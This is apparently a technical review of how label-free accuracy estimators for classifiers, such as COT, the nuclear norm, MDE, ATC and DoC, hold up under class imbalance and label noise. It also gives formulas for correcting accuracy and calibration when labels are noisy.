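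Deng and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the nuclear norm implicitly assumes no strong label shift. They fitted their regression lines on balanced sets, and they confirmed in tests on long-tailed versions of ImageNet that the nuclear norm's estimates become inaccurate under severe skew.

In the 2025 benchmark, Deng and colleagues ranked 66 networks on iWildCam, a set of animal images with 182 unevenly represented classes. They compared each score with macro-F1, the average of F1 over the classes. The rank correlation was −0.415 for class entropy and −0.190 for IM, so both tended to favour the worse networks. This is probably because better networks reproduced the true skew more faithfully, which made their predictions less even. The nuclear norm and COT still ranked the networks well, with correlations of 0.876 and 0.864, but average confidence did slightly better, at 0.912. All the networks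 were evaluated on the same target, so these figures do not show whether a score is comparable between targets with different skews.

One way to avoid the problem is to leave spread out. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, use the same kind of output matrix as the nuclear norm but treat each entry separately:

$$\left(\frac1{mK}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{k=1}^K p_i(k)^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

MaNo normalises the network's raw scores differently when its predictions are uncertain, and the paper proves that the resulting value depends only on the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. For a perfect, fully confident classifier with $K$ classes, the value is $K^{-1/4}$ regardless of the class frequencies, which is 0.84 with two classes and 0.56 with ten. A classifier that confidently puts everything in one class gets the same value, so MaNo can't detect that failure because it ignores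 how predictions are spread across classes.

### The case for COT

Lu and colleagues designed COT to correct a bias in average confidence. In the formula above, average confidence corresponds to giving each example its most probable label, with no limit on how many examples each class receives. This gives the lowest possible estimated error. COT also looks for the assignment with the lowest error, but only among those that match the source's class frequencies, so its estimated error is never lower than that of average confidence.

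Suppose a classifier predicts "healthy" for eight scans and "sick" for two, each with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. If half the source patients were sick, COT has to assign five labels of each kind, so three of the scans predicted as healthy get the label "sick". Each of those three contributes an error of 0.9 and each of the other seven contributes 0.1, so the average estimated error is 34%.

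If half of the ten patients are sick, at least three predictions are wrong, so COT's 34% is much closer to the true error rate than 10% is. But if only two are sick and the classifier is calibrated on these patients, the expected error is 10%, and COT overestimates it by 24 percentage points.

When the target has the same class frequencies as the source, COT's estimated error is also at least $d/2$. COT must assign at least a share $d$ of the examples a label other than the predicted one. Such a label cannot have a probability above 0.5, so each of these examples has a transport cost of at least 0.5. Average confidence has no such lower bound, so its estimated error is near zero for a classifier that puts nearly every example in one class with full confidence, however large $d$ is.

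The protection weakens if the class frequencies change. Let $s$ be the share of examples that would have to change class to turn the target's frequencies into the source's. Lu and colleagues show that the lower bound becomes $d/2-s$, which is useless once $s$ reaches $d/2$. With a balanced source, $d$ and $s$ are both 40% for the classifier that splits its predictions evenly on a 90/10 target. If that classifier is fully confident, COT estimates zero error, although at least 40% of the classifier's predictions are wrong.

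The two-class classifier from the previous section illustrates both directions. It is 95% accurate on one class, which it predicts with 90% confidence, and 65% accurate on the other, which it predicts with 70% confidence. The source is again balanced, and the figures come from the formulas.

| Target class frequencies | True accuracy | Average confidence | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 92% | 87.8% | 56.6% |
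| 50/50 | 80% | 83% | 71% |
| 10/90 | 68% | 78.2% | 74.6% |

COT underestimates accuracy by 35 points when the easy class dominates. When the hard class dominates, it overestimates accuracy by almost seven points, because the classifier mistakes so many examples of the second class for the first that its predictions are nearly balanced, at 41% and 59%. COT also underestimates accuracy by nine points on the balanced target. Unlike ATC and DoC, it does not adjust its estimate to match source accuracy, so it can be wrong even when the target data has the same distribution as the source data.

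### How COT performed in tests

Lu and colleagues first measured $d$ on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Average confidence and the disagreement estimator had larger errors when the gap between predicted and true class frequencies was larger, while COT's error depended only weakly on the gap. However, these sets have the same true class frequencies as the source, so the comparison shows how COT behaves when its main assumption holds exactly. Lu and colleagues also note that they have no theory for why a larger gap should accompany worse calibration.

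They then compared the estimators on eleven datasets. They also tested COTT, a version of COT that replaces the average cost with the share of examples whose cost exceeds a threshold. The table shows some of the results, as mean absolute errors in percentage points. The ATC results use maximum confidence.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.10 | 8.53 | 4.20 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
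| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 10.83 | 8.76 | 6.80 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, natural variants | 8.50 | 7.43 | 3.57 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object within each class | 31.37 | 30.54 | 19.93 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17, pathology images | 9.44 | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.54 | 0.96 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT had a smaller estimation error than average confidence in all 17 comparisons in the paper, although two of the 17 rows, for different datasets, agree in seven of their eight figures, so one is probably a copying mistake. COT's advantage mattered most under severe shifts. On some versions of Nonliving-26, ATC estimated an error of around 10% when the true error was close to 100%. These results are strong evidence for COT on data with stable class frequencies.

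CivilComments is one of four datasets in the comparison whose class frequencies differ between source and target. Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's overestimate of the error on CivilComments to this difference. That cannot be the whole explanation, because COT uses the same source frequencies and was off by only 1.23 points. COTT's threshold probably amplified the effect of the mismatch.

The paper reports that overestimates were generally uncommon. This is unsurprising, since most targets in its benchmarks have the same class frequencies as the source, and it is weak evidence about how often overestimates would occur in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

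Lu and colleagues also tested a mild label shift by drawing new class frequencies at random and resampling the target sets to match. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COT's error rose only from 2.17 to 2.76 points, while COTT's rose from 1.70 to 4.00 and was then slightly worse than ATC's 3.93. In most of the other settings, COT or COTT remained the best method.

This test may have been milder than its description implies. According to the paper, the class frequencies came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, with parameters equal to 50 times the original frequencies. With ten equally common classes, this would move about 17% of the examples to a different class on average. COT would then estimate an error of about 17% for a perfect classifier, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 0.6 points across the corrupted sets. If the parameter was actually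 50 for every class, only about 5% of the examples would move. The result is therefore weak evidence that COT tolerates skew.

Small target sets cause a similar problem because chance alone makes their class frequencies uneven. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that COT performed worse when there were only one or two target examples per class. They recommend an average of at least ten per class. Their version of COT uses a different distance and halves the result, but it simplifies to the same formula.

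Ten examples per class may be too few to estimate the error of an accurate classifier. If we draw 100 examples from ten equally common classes, about 12% of them, on average, would have to change class to make the sample exactly balanced. COT would therefore estimate an error of about 12% for a perfect classifier. With 10,000 examples, the estimate falls to about 1%.

### A test on radar detectors

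The largest reported advantage for this approach comes from radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests two estimators, probabilistic optimal transport (POT) and thresholded probabilistic optimal transport (TPOT). Their formulas are the same as those of COT and COTT, so the study is in effect a new test of both methods on a different kind of data.

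The detectors had to recognise ships and buoys among radar echoes from the sea. A coastal radar in Yantai, China, recorded 71 groups of echoes over three days in November 2022, in conditions from calm to moderately rough. Zang and colleagues added echoes from a simulated target to increase the number of classes. They trained eight detectors, two for each of four sea states, each on a single group. They then estimated each detector's error on each of the other 70 groups, which gave 560 estimates.

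To measure accuracy, they sorted the test groups into ranges of the detector's true error, calculated the mean absolute error within each range, and averaged those means with equal weight. The two-class task was to tell targets from background, and the larger tasks also required identifying the type of target. The table gives these balanced errors in percentage points.

| Estimator | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes | Five classes |
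|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 35.81 | 36.96 | 38.28 |
| DoC | 31.45 | 32.50 | 33.74 | 35.11 |
| ATC, maximum confidence | 27.09 | 29.48 | 30.42 | 31.82 |
| POT | 3.76 | 4.67 | 7.94 | 9.51 |
| TPOT | 2.17 | 2.86 | 4.77 | 6.20 |

The averaging method partly explains the wide gap. The confidence-based estimators were furthest off on the groups where a detector did badly, and the method gives those groups more weight than an ordinary MAE would if there were few of them. Still, a radar operator most needs a warning in those conditions.

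Zang and colleagues prove the same lower bound for POT that Lu and colleagues prove for COT. If the class frequencies stay the same, the estimated error is at least $d/2$. In the tests, most estimates from POT and TPOT stayed above this bound, though Zang and colleagues don't claim that it is guaranteed for TPOT. Many estimates from average confidence and ATC fell below the bound, especially with more classes.

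None of this tests class skew, because Zang and colleagues did not deliberately vary the true class frequencies, and they do not report how much those frequencies differed between groups. They assume that the frequencies changed little between training and deployment and that most of the loss of accuracy came from changes in the sea's echoes. That assumption could easily fail elsewhere. If a detector were trained on equal numbers of target and background echoes and then used where only 1% of echoes came from a target, POT would estimate an error of 49% even if the detector were perfect.

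The paper acknowledges a further weakness, which applies to every score in this section. The scores can miss errors that leave the overall class frequencies unchanged. If a detector mistakes 50 ships for buoys and 50 buoys for ships, the spread of its predictions is the same as if all 100 were right. In the extreme case, a fully confident classifier that swaps two equally common classes has an accuracy of zero, a nuclear norm of 1 and a COT error of zero.

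### How wrong source labels affect COT

COT takes its reference frequencies from the source labels, so label noise matters if it changes how often each class appears. With symmetric noise, the recorded frequency of class $k$ is

$$\tilde\pi_s(k)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_s(k)+\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}\bigl(1-\pi_s(k)\bigr).$$

If the source is balanced, label noise does not change the recorded class frequencies, because each class loses as many examples as it gains. If the source is skewed, noise makes it look more balanced than it is. With two classes at 90/10 and a noise rate of 10%, the recorded frequencies are 82/18. COT would then estimate an error of 8% for a perfect, fully confident classifier on a target with the same 90/10 mix.

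Noise in one direction skews the recorded class frequencies even when the source is balanced. Suppose annotators label a fifth of the second class as the first and make no other mistakes. The noise rate is again 10%, but the recorded frequencies are now 60/40, so COT would estimate an error of 10% for the perfect classifier on a balanced target. The relabelling that Chen and colleagues applied to CIFAR-10 has a smaller effect. At a noise rate of 10%, its three one-way changes each move 2% of all examples to another class and the swaps between cats and dogs cancel out, so the estimated error would be 6%.

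Wrong labels in the reference frequencies can shift COT's estimate by at most the noise rate $\varepsilon$, because at most that share of the reference labels changes class. The shift can go in either direction. If a classifier overpredicts the same class that annotators overuse, the recorded frequencies will match its predictions better than the true ones would, and COT will underestimate the classifier's error.

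A hospital can avoid this problem if it knows its class frequencies from another source, such as confirmed diagnoses. Lu and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that COT does not need the individual labels, since one can generate reference labels from the frequencies alone.

This does not protect COT from label noise in temperature scaling, which both papers apply beforehand. In the earlier example with ten balanced classes, 90% accuracy and 10% symmetric noise, the reference frequencies stay correct, but measured accuracy falls by 8.9 points. If the fitted temperature lowers average confidence by the same amount, and the predictions on an unshifted target are also balanced, COT gives the same estimate as average confidence, so its estimated error also rises by 8.9 points.

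COTT uses source labels in one more way. It first applies COT's matching to the source validation set, then chooses the cost threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the measured validation error:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbb 1[\text{cost}_j\ge t]=1-A_S.$$

COTT's estimate for the target is the share of target examples with a cost of at least $t$. It therefore depends on the source's class frequencies, the accuracy measured on the source and, after temperature scaling, the fitted temperature. In the ten-class example, the threshold has to fall until another 8.9% of the validation examples have costs at or above it. As with ATC, the share of target examples affected can be much larger or smaller.

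## What published class-imbalance tests found

According to the formulas, skewed classes should harm scores based on the spread of predictions more than scores based on confidence alone. Three published experiments test this on long-tailed image sets. All three start from corrupted photographs with equal numbers in every class, then remove images so that class sizes fall exponentially from the most common class to the rarest, with a chosen imbalance ratio.

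The ratios were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows how severe each one is, according to the formulas, for a set with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet.

| Imbalance ratio | Share of examples that would have to change class to restore balance | Normalised nuclear norm of a perfect, fully confident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3% | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 0.997 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 0.991 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.974 |
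| 0.1 | 27% | 0.950 |

The nuclear norm changes little until the ratio falls below 0.4, and its loss then triples between 0.4 and 0.2. In the experiments, it also breaks down in this range.

### The nuclear norm on long-tailed ImageNet

Deng and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2023. They tested a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the ImageNet validation images with 19 types of corruption at the second of five strengths. They fitted a regression line for each score on the balanced sets and checked whether the long-tailed sets fell near it.

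The nuclear norm and information maximisation (IM) still gave reasonable estimates at ratios of 0.4 and above. At 0.2 and below, the skew affected both, and existing methods such as ATC were steadier. This reversed the nuclear norm's small lead on balanced data, where its $R^2$ for the same network was 0.991, compared with 0.978 for ATC. The paper shows the results under severe skew only as scatter plots, so the size of the errors is unclear.

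Deng and colleagues also point to three naturally imbalanced test sets: artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, ObjectNet, and a set of bird paintings. With the nuclear norm, all three fell close to the line. This is some evidence that the measure still works under ordinary class imbalance, but the paper gives no imbalance ratios for these sets, and they differ from the source in style as well as in class frequencies.

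### An energy score on long-tailed CIFAR-10

The second test comes from Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*. Their score starts from the energy of each example, which combines the network's raw scores $f_j(x)$ before they become probabilities:

$$Z(x)=-T\ln\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. An example with one very large raw score has a very low energy, and average energy rises as corruption gets worse and accuracy falls. Meta-distribution energy (MDE) then compares each example's energy with those of all $m$ examples in the target set:

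$$\text{MDE}=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{e^{Z(x_i)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}e^{Z(x_l)}}.$$

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what the score measures:

$$\text{MDE}=\ln m+\ln\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{Z(x_i)}\Bigr)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} Z(x_i).$$

The last two terms cancel when all examples have the same energy, and their sum grows as the energies move apart. Four examples with an energy of −5 each give an MDE of 1.39, and so do four with −50 each. Two examples at −10 and two at −2 give 4.69. MDE therefore measures how unequal the energies are, regardless of their average level. A regression line converts MDE into an accuracy.

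Peng and colleagues tested MDE against the nuclear norm on long-tailed versions of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, again at the second corruption strength. The network was apparently VGG-11, an older convolutional design that was their default in this part of the study. MDE had the lower mean absolute error throughout. It was fairly robust at ratios of 0.4 and above, but at 0.2 and below the skew seriously affected it too. In their introduction, Peng and colleagues call MDE effective in class-imbalanced scenarios, but their limitations list fits this result better, since it includes class imbalance among the "extreme" shifts on which MDE sometimes performs poorly.

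MDE's lead over the nuclear norm is weak evidence that MDE resists skew, because it was already ahead on standard test sets. For VGG-11, the $R^2$ was 0.974 for MDE and 0.910 for the nuclear norm. Across four naturally shifted sets, MDE's average error was 1.78 points and the nuclear norm's was 3.42. The increase in error between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 0.1 would be a fairer measure of robustness, but the results appear only in a chart. The nuclear norm baseline may also be too weak, since Deng and colleagues had reported an $R^2$ of 0.988 for it with the same architecture and the same corrupted images.

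Anyone repeating the test would need to know whether the regression line came from balanced sets. Peng and colleagues do not specify this, although the standard corrupted sets they use elsewhere are balanced. The printed formula also depends on the number of examples, through the term $\ln m$. If the most common class keeps all of its 1,000 images, a ratio of 0.1 leaves about 4,090 of the original 10,000, which lowers MDE by 0.89 even if the distribution of energies stays the same. Peng and colleagues probably corrected for size, since their estimates were good on natural test sets of very different sizes. Anyone applying the formula as printed can avoid this effect by first cutting all the sets to the same size.

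### Eight scores on one vision transformer

The most informative of the three tests is in the 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues. They again used a ViT, long-tailed versions of the corrupted ImageNet sets and regression lines fitted on balanced sets, but this time compared eight scores. Two of them are new here:

- Class transport distance (CTD) looks only at which class the network predicts for each image. With equal class frequencies as the reference, it is the share of predictions that would have to change class to make all classes equally common.
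- SoftmaxCorr multiplies each example's class probabilities together in pairs, averages the products into a matrix $C=\frac1m P^\top P$, and measures how similar $C$ is to a diagonal matrix of expected class frequencies. It is highest when predictions are confident and follow those frequencies.

The next table compares the long-tailed results with the balanced ones. The second column shows $R^2$ values for a ViT on the balanced corrupted sets, and the third shows the paper's average $R^2$ values over four benchmarks and several networks.

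| Score | Balanced $R^2$, ViT | Balanced $R^2$, average | Long-tailed sets, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.970 | 0.863 | Aligned with accuracy at every ratio |
| DoC | 0.970 | 0.865 | Aligned with accuracy at every ratio |
| Nuclear norm | 0.991 | 0.984 | Less reliable below 0.4 |
| COT | 0.984 | 0.971 | Less reliable below 0.4 |
| IM | 0.970 | 0.964 | Less reliable below 0.4 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.902 | 0.899 | Less reliable below 0.4 |
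| CTD | 0.868 | 0.935 | Poor at every ratio |
| Class entropy | 0.885 | 0.914 | Poor at every ratio |

The best score therefore depends on the class mix. The nuclear norm does best on balanced data, with an average $R^2$ of 0.984 against 0.863 for average confidence, but average confidence is safer when the rarest class is less than about a fifth the size of the most common one. The experiment has no data for size ratios between 0.2 and 0.4.

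Some of the printed averages do not match the benchmark results. Averaging the four benchmark figures gives 0.842 for class entropy (printed as 0.914), 0.944 for IM (printed as 0.964) and 0.874 for average confidence (printed as 0.863). The nuclear norm's printed average is correct and is still clearly the highest, but class entropy now ranks below average confidence.

The apparent robustness of average confidence and DoC is a single finding, because for any given network DoC is average confidence plus a constant. The two are therefore almost interchangeable once a line is fitted, and their $R^2$ values differ by at most 0.001 for all five networks on the corrupted ImageNet sets.

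The choice of network also favoured average confidence, which already tracked the ViT's accuracy closely on balanced data. Its low overall average comes largely from other networks, such as ConvNeXt on the same images (0.543, compared with 0.967 for the nuclear norm) and a ResNet-101 on photographs of birds (0.533, compared with 0.987). Deng and colleagues did not report a long-tailed test for either network. For networks like these, average confidence could be the worse choice even on skewed data, because it trails the nuclear norm by so much on balanced data.

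The large number of classes probably also helped, because a confidence-based estimator's errors on individual classes tend to average out over many classes. Suppose DoC's overall estimate is correct on a balanced set, its errors on individual classes have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the rare classes are chosen at random. At a ratio of 0.1, the formula then gives a typical error of 3.3 points with ten classes and 0.3 points with 1,000. The errors would average out less if related classes were rare together. This would happen if class sizes followed ImageNet's usual numbering, which lists similar objects side by side. The published description mentions only one way of ordering the classes.

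A clinic with only two or seven diagnoses cannot count on such averaging. The test also does not cover networks trained on imbalanced data, and Li and colleagues write that class imbalance often makes a network's overly optimistic outputs worse. The ImageNet test therefore does not show that DoC is robust to class imbalance in general.

Class entropy and CTD did poorly even at a ratio of 0.8, where changing the class of only 3% of the images would restore balance. Such a mild skew is unlikely to ruin a score that worked before. These two scores already had the lowest $R^2$ of the eight on balanced data for this network, which probably explains much of the scatter at the milder ratios.

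SoftmaxCorr did worse than expected from its definition. Deng and colleagues define its reference frequencies as the average predictions of a large image-and-text model on the target set, which should follow any skew. A perfect, fully confident classifier scores 1 at any imbalance ratio if the reference is correct, but about 0.84 at a ratio of 0.1 if the reference frequencies are equal. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the reference as fixed, for example uniform. The decline below 0.4 could therefore mean that the large model estimated the frequencies badly, or that the test used a uniform reference.

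The plots also cannot show whether class imbalance affects COT or the nuclear norm more. When COT uses equal class frequencies as its reference, it gives a perfect classifier an estimated error of 27% at a ratio of 0.1. The nuclear norm's fall to 0.950 corresponds to a loss of only about five points on a line drawn through a perfect classifier and one that puts everything in a single class. The formulas suggest that COT is much more sensitive to imbalance, but Deng and colleagues place both in the same group.

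### Ranking networks on naturally imbalanced data

The benchmark also has a second task, ranking many networks on one target set. Two of the target sets, iWildCam and ImageNet-A, are naturally imbalanced. iWildCam is the set of animal images on which class entropy and IM tended to rank worse networks higher. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. The table gives rank correlations with true performance, with signs set so that higher is better.

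| Score | iWildCam | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| MaNo | 0.931 | 0.781 |
| Average confidence | 0.912 | 0.754 |
| DoC | 0.911 | 0.880 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.876 | 0.839 |
| COT | 0.864 | 0.757 |
| ATC | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| CTD | 0.827 | −0.211 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.619 | 0.964 |
| IM | −0.190 | 0.579 |
| Class entropy | −0.415 | −0.554 |

Class entropy ranked the networks in roughly the wrong order on both iWildCam and ImageNet-A, which is stronger evidence against it than the long-tailed plots provide. On iWildCam, average confidence did well, and MaNo, which ignores the spread of predictions, did best. The nuclear norm was close behind on iWildCam and ahead of both on ImageNet-A, so it still worked under natural imbalance.

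The order of SoftmaxCorr and CTD reversed between the two sets. SoftmaxCorr's 0.619 on iWildCam does not support Deng and colleagues' claim that it stays strong on both. CTD's 0.827 is surprisingly high, because if CTD compared predictions with equal class frequencies, it should have failed much as class entropy did. The paper's definition mentions both equal class frequencies and the source's label frequencies as the reference, and using the source's frequencies would explain the good result.

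The iWildCam test measured true performance by macro-F1, which gives an animal with few images as much weight as the most common one. A network that improves on common animals but gets worse on rare ones can gain accuracy while its macro-F1 falls. The correlation of 0.912 therefore does not show how well average confidence would rank the same networks by accuracy, nor does it give an error in percentage points.

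Average confidence did much worse on Camelyon17 than on iWildCam, so success on one real-world dataset doesn't guarantee success on another. On Camelyon17, where networks detect tumours in pathology images, its rank correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.772 for the nuclear norm.

### Two-class data under label shift and covariate shift

The long-tailed tests cover many classes and moderate shifts. Moreo studied two classes and much larger shifts in a 2025 comparison of accuracy prediction, calibration and quantification (estimating how common each class is in an unlabelled set).

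The label-shift experiments used ten tabular datasets and four types of classifier. Each combination of dataset and classifier was tested on 100 samples of 250 examples, 4,000 samples in all, with the share of positives in each sample chosen at random between 0 and 100%. The covariate-shift experiments used three language models trained to recognise positive reviews from one website and tested on mixtures of reviews from that site and another. They covered six pairs of sites and 1,800 samples. The review datasets had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so only the label-shift experiments test class skew.

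The accuracy predictors were ATC, DoC and LEAP, a 2024 method that estimates the target's class frequencies and then solves linear equations for the accuracy. DoC had an advantage over its counterpart in the ImageNet tests because Moreo fitted its regression on 100 validation samples with deliberately varied class frequencies, whereas Deng and colleagues fitted their lines only on balanced sets.

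Moreo also adapted each predictor to the other two tasks. To estimate class frequencies, he applied it separately to the examples the classifier labeled positive and those it labeled negative. If an estimated 80% of 100 positive predictions and 90% of 150 negative ones are correct, there are about 80 positives in the first group and 15 in the second, so the estimate for the whole sample is $80+15=95$ positives, or 38%. For calibration, he applied the predictor to groups of examples with similar classifier outputs.

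The table gives average ranks under label shift, where a lower number is better.

| Method | Calibration, 16 methods | Class frequencies, 13 methods |
|---|---|---|
| DoC | 9.79 | 6.10 |
| LEAP | 10.00 | 6.90 |
| ATC | 11.28 | 7.60 |
| Best method in the comparison | 5.48 | 4.09 |

DoC was the best of the three methods on both tasks, and ATC was the worst. But for calibration, all three ranked below Platt scaling (average rank 9.75), a standard correction that doesn't account for shift.

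The size of the errors depended heavily on the classifier. In the pageblocks.5 dataset, only 2.1% of the examples are positive. With logistic regression, the average error in the estimated share of positives was 21.3 points for ATC, 6.8 for DoC and 6.0 for LEAP. With naive Bayes, a classifier known for poor calibration, the errors were 22.3, 16.2 and 36.8 points. LEAP had the smallest error of the three with logistic regression but the largest with naive Bayes, even though it is designed specifically for label shift.

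These figures are indirect evidence about accuracy estimates, because a method can estimate the number of positives well and accuracy badly, or the reverse. In the example above, overestimating the number of correct positive predictions by ten and underestimating the number of correct negative ones by ten would leave the accuracy estimate exactly right, but the estimated number of positives would be 20 too high. Overestimating both by ten would leave the estimated number of positives exactly right, but the estimated number of correct predictions would be 20 too high.

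The type of shift mattered more than the task a method was designed for. TransCal, a calibration method for covariate shift, gave the best class-frequency estimates under covariate shift but had the worst average rank of all 13 methods under label shift. Moreo describes the two rankings as almost mirror images, with DoC as the notable exception. In calibration, however, DoC was among the two best methods under covariate shift but 13th of 16 under label shift. Under covariate shift, dedicated accuracy predictors generally predicted accuracy better than methods adapted from calibration or class-frequency estimation.

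### A ranking by fragility

The table ranks the estimators from most to least fragile under class imbalance. The order is a judgement because the tests used different data and measures, and adjacent estimators could easily swap places.

| Place | Estimator | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class entropy | Negative rank correlations on iWildCam and ImageNet-A; poor on every long-tailed set | Well: many networks and printed figures |
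| 2 | IM | −0.190 on iWildCam; unreliable at ratios of 0.2 and below | Fairly well, but the long-tailed results are plots for one type of network |
| 3 | CTD | Poor on every long-tailed set; −0.211 on ImageNet-A but 0.827 on iWildCam | Weakly: the results conflict and the reference frequencies are unclear |
| 4 | COT and SoftmaxCorr | Less reliable below 0.4 | Weakly: one network, one class order and a figure without a table |
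| 5 | Nuclear norm | Unreliable at 0.2 and below; good on both naturally imbalanced sets | Fairly well: two research groups and two types of network, but no table of long-tailed errors |
| 6 | MDE | Lower error than the nuclear norm, but seriously affected at 0.2 and below | Weakly: one network, one comparison and a figure without a table |
| 7 | ATC, DoC and average confidence | Steadier than the nuclear norm on long-tailed ImageNet | Weakly: one type of network, and figures without tables |

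COT comes before the nuclear norm only because of the formulas. COT's place applies only when the reference frequencies do not match the class skew.

The three estimators ranked last are less fragile than the others but not necessarily robust, and their order is unsettled. DoC ranked higher than ATC in Moreo's label-shift tests, but those ranks are for calibration and estimating class frequencies, not for estimating accuracy, and DoC's regression had already been fitted to data with varied class frequencies.

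The table omits several estimators for lack of evidence. No published long-tailed test appears to cover disagreement between networks, the Fréchet distance or newer scores. One newer score, proposed by Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, is based on how strongly the target data would change the network's last layer in one training step. The paper compares it with eight others on 11 benchmarks, which cover corruptions, new domains and new subpopulations but do not isolate label shift. Computing the score involves assigning low-confidence examples random labels drawn evenly from all the classes, so target data with skewed classes could plausibly distort it.

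## Correcting estimates for label noise and class frequencies

Much of the error that wrong labels and changed class frequencies cause in accuracy estimates can be corrected. A hospital that knows how often its source labels are wrong can correct its measured accuracy without finding the individual mistakes. If it can also estimate how common each class is at the new site, it can recompute the accuracy for those class frequencies. Both corrections depend on assumptions about the data, and noisy labels can make the correction for class frequencies less accurate.

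### Recovering accuracy when the noise rate is known

Solving the earlier formula for measured accuracy under symmetric noise gives the true accuracy:

$$a=\frac{\tilde a-\varepsilon/(K-1)}{1-\varepsilon K/(K-1)}.$$

In the ten-class example, with a measured accuracy of 81.1% and 10% noise, the formula gives $0.8/0.889$, or 90%. Using this corrected accuracy as $A_S$ raises the DoC estimate from 71.1% back to 80% and lowers the ATC threshold from 0.80 back to 0.62. For score plus regression, one can apply the formula to the final estimate, because the noise changed every accuracy by the same linear function.

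The correction increases sampling error. In this case, with 1,000 validation examples, the standard error rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. But with two classes and 40% noise, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies the standard error by five.

An error in the noise rate also carries through. If the hospital assumes a rate $\varepsilon'$ when the true rate is $\varepsilon$, its corrected accuracy $\hat a$ satisfies

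$$\hat a-\frac1K=\left(a-\frac1K\right)\frac{1-\varepsilon K/(K-1)}{1-\varepsilon' K/(K-1)}.$$

In the example, assuming 5% noise gives an accuracy of 85.3%, and assuming 15% gives 95.3%, so each percentage point of error in the assumed noise rate shifts the estimate by about one point. Any assumed rate between 0 and 18% leaves a smaller error than no correction. A rate above 18.9%, the measured share of errors, would give an accuracy above 100%, so the rate of symmetric noise cannot exceed 18.9% here.

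Experts can estimate the noise rate by checking a random sample of labels. Suppose they check 200 and find 20 wrong. The estimated rate of 10% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, which adds uncertainty to the corrected accuracy. But the hospital can also use the 200 checked labels to measure the classifier's accuracy directly, with the same standard error and no assumption about the type of noise. The formula is therefore most useful when the hospital already knows the rate, for example from an audit of the same annotators' earlier work. Penso describes another such case, in which data owners randomise their labels at a chosen rate to protect privacy.

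For noise that depends on the true class, the single rate becomes a matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is again the probability that an example of class $i$ has the label $j$. Let $M_{ji}$ be the share of validation examples that belong to class $i$ and that the classifier predicts as $j$, and let $\tilde M$ be the same table with recorded labels in place of true classes. Then $\tilde M=MT$, and so

$$a=\operatorname{tr}(M)=\operatorname{tr}(\tilde M\,T^{-1}),$$

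where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries, which are the correct predictions.

This correction can restore a ranking that noise has reversed. In the earlier comparison of two models, where annotators mistook 40% of the second class for the first, the model with a true accuracy of 90% had a measured accuracy of only 70%, below that of a slightly worse model. The better model predicts the second class for 60% of all examples, and half of those, or 30% of the total, are labeled "second". Since only 60% of second-class examples keep their label, the model correctly predicts the second class for 30% / 0.6 = 50% of all examples. It correctly predicts the first class for another 40%, so its corrected accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 89% for the other model.

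Penso's derivation assumes that, among images of the same true class, labeling errors are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. That assumption fails for errors on hard images and for labels that the classifier suggested. In these cases, the hospital needs checked labels rather than a noise matrix.

### Calibrating from noisy labels

Temperature scaling can use the same formula. Penso's noise-robust version sorts the validation examples by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. It measures each group's accuracy on the noisy labels, corrects that accuracy with the formula, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It then picks the temperature that brings average confidence closest to corrected accuracy across the groups. Only the average noise in each group matters, so the method doesn't need to identify which labels are wrong.

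At a known noise rate of 20%, the correction removed most of the increase in calibration error that Penso had measured. The table shows the error in percentage points for the three networks discussed earlier.

| Network | No scaling | Scaling, correct labels | Scaling, noisy labels | Noise-robust scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 3.51 | 1.98 | 18.75 | 3.04 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-18 | 1.92 | 1.52 | 11.90 | 1.45 |
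| Colon tissue, ResNet-18 | 13.14 | 2.19 | 11.94 | 2.37 |

For the skin-lesion network, the method did little better than no scaling. The network's validation set had only 1,001 images, or about 67 per group, so the corrected group accuracies were probably imprecise. In Penso's separate test on colon tissue, the method still did much better than ordinary scaling when given any of a wide range of wrong noise rates.

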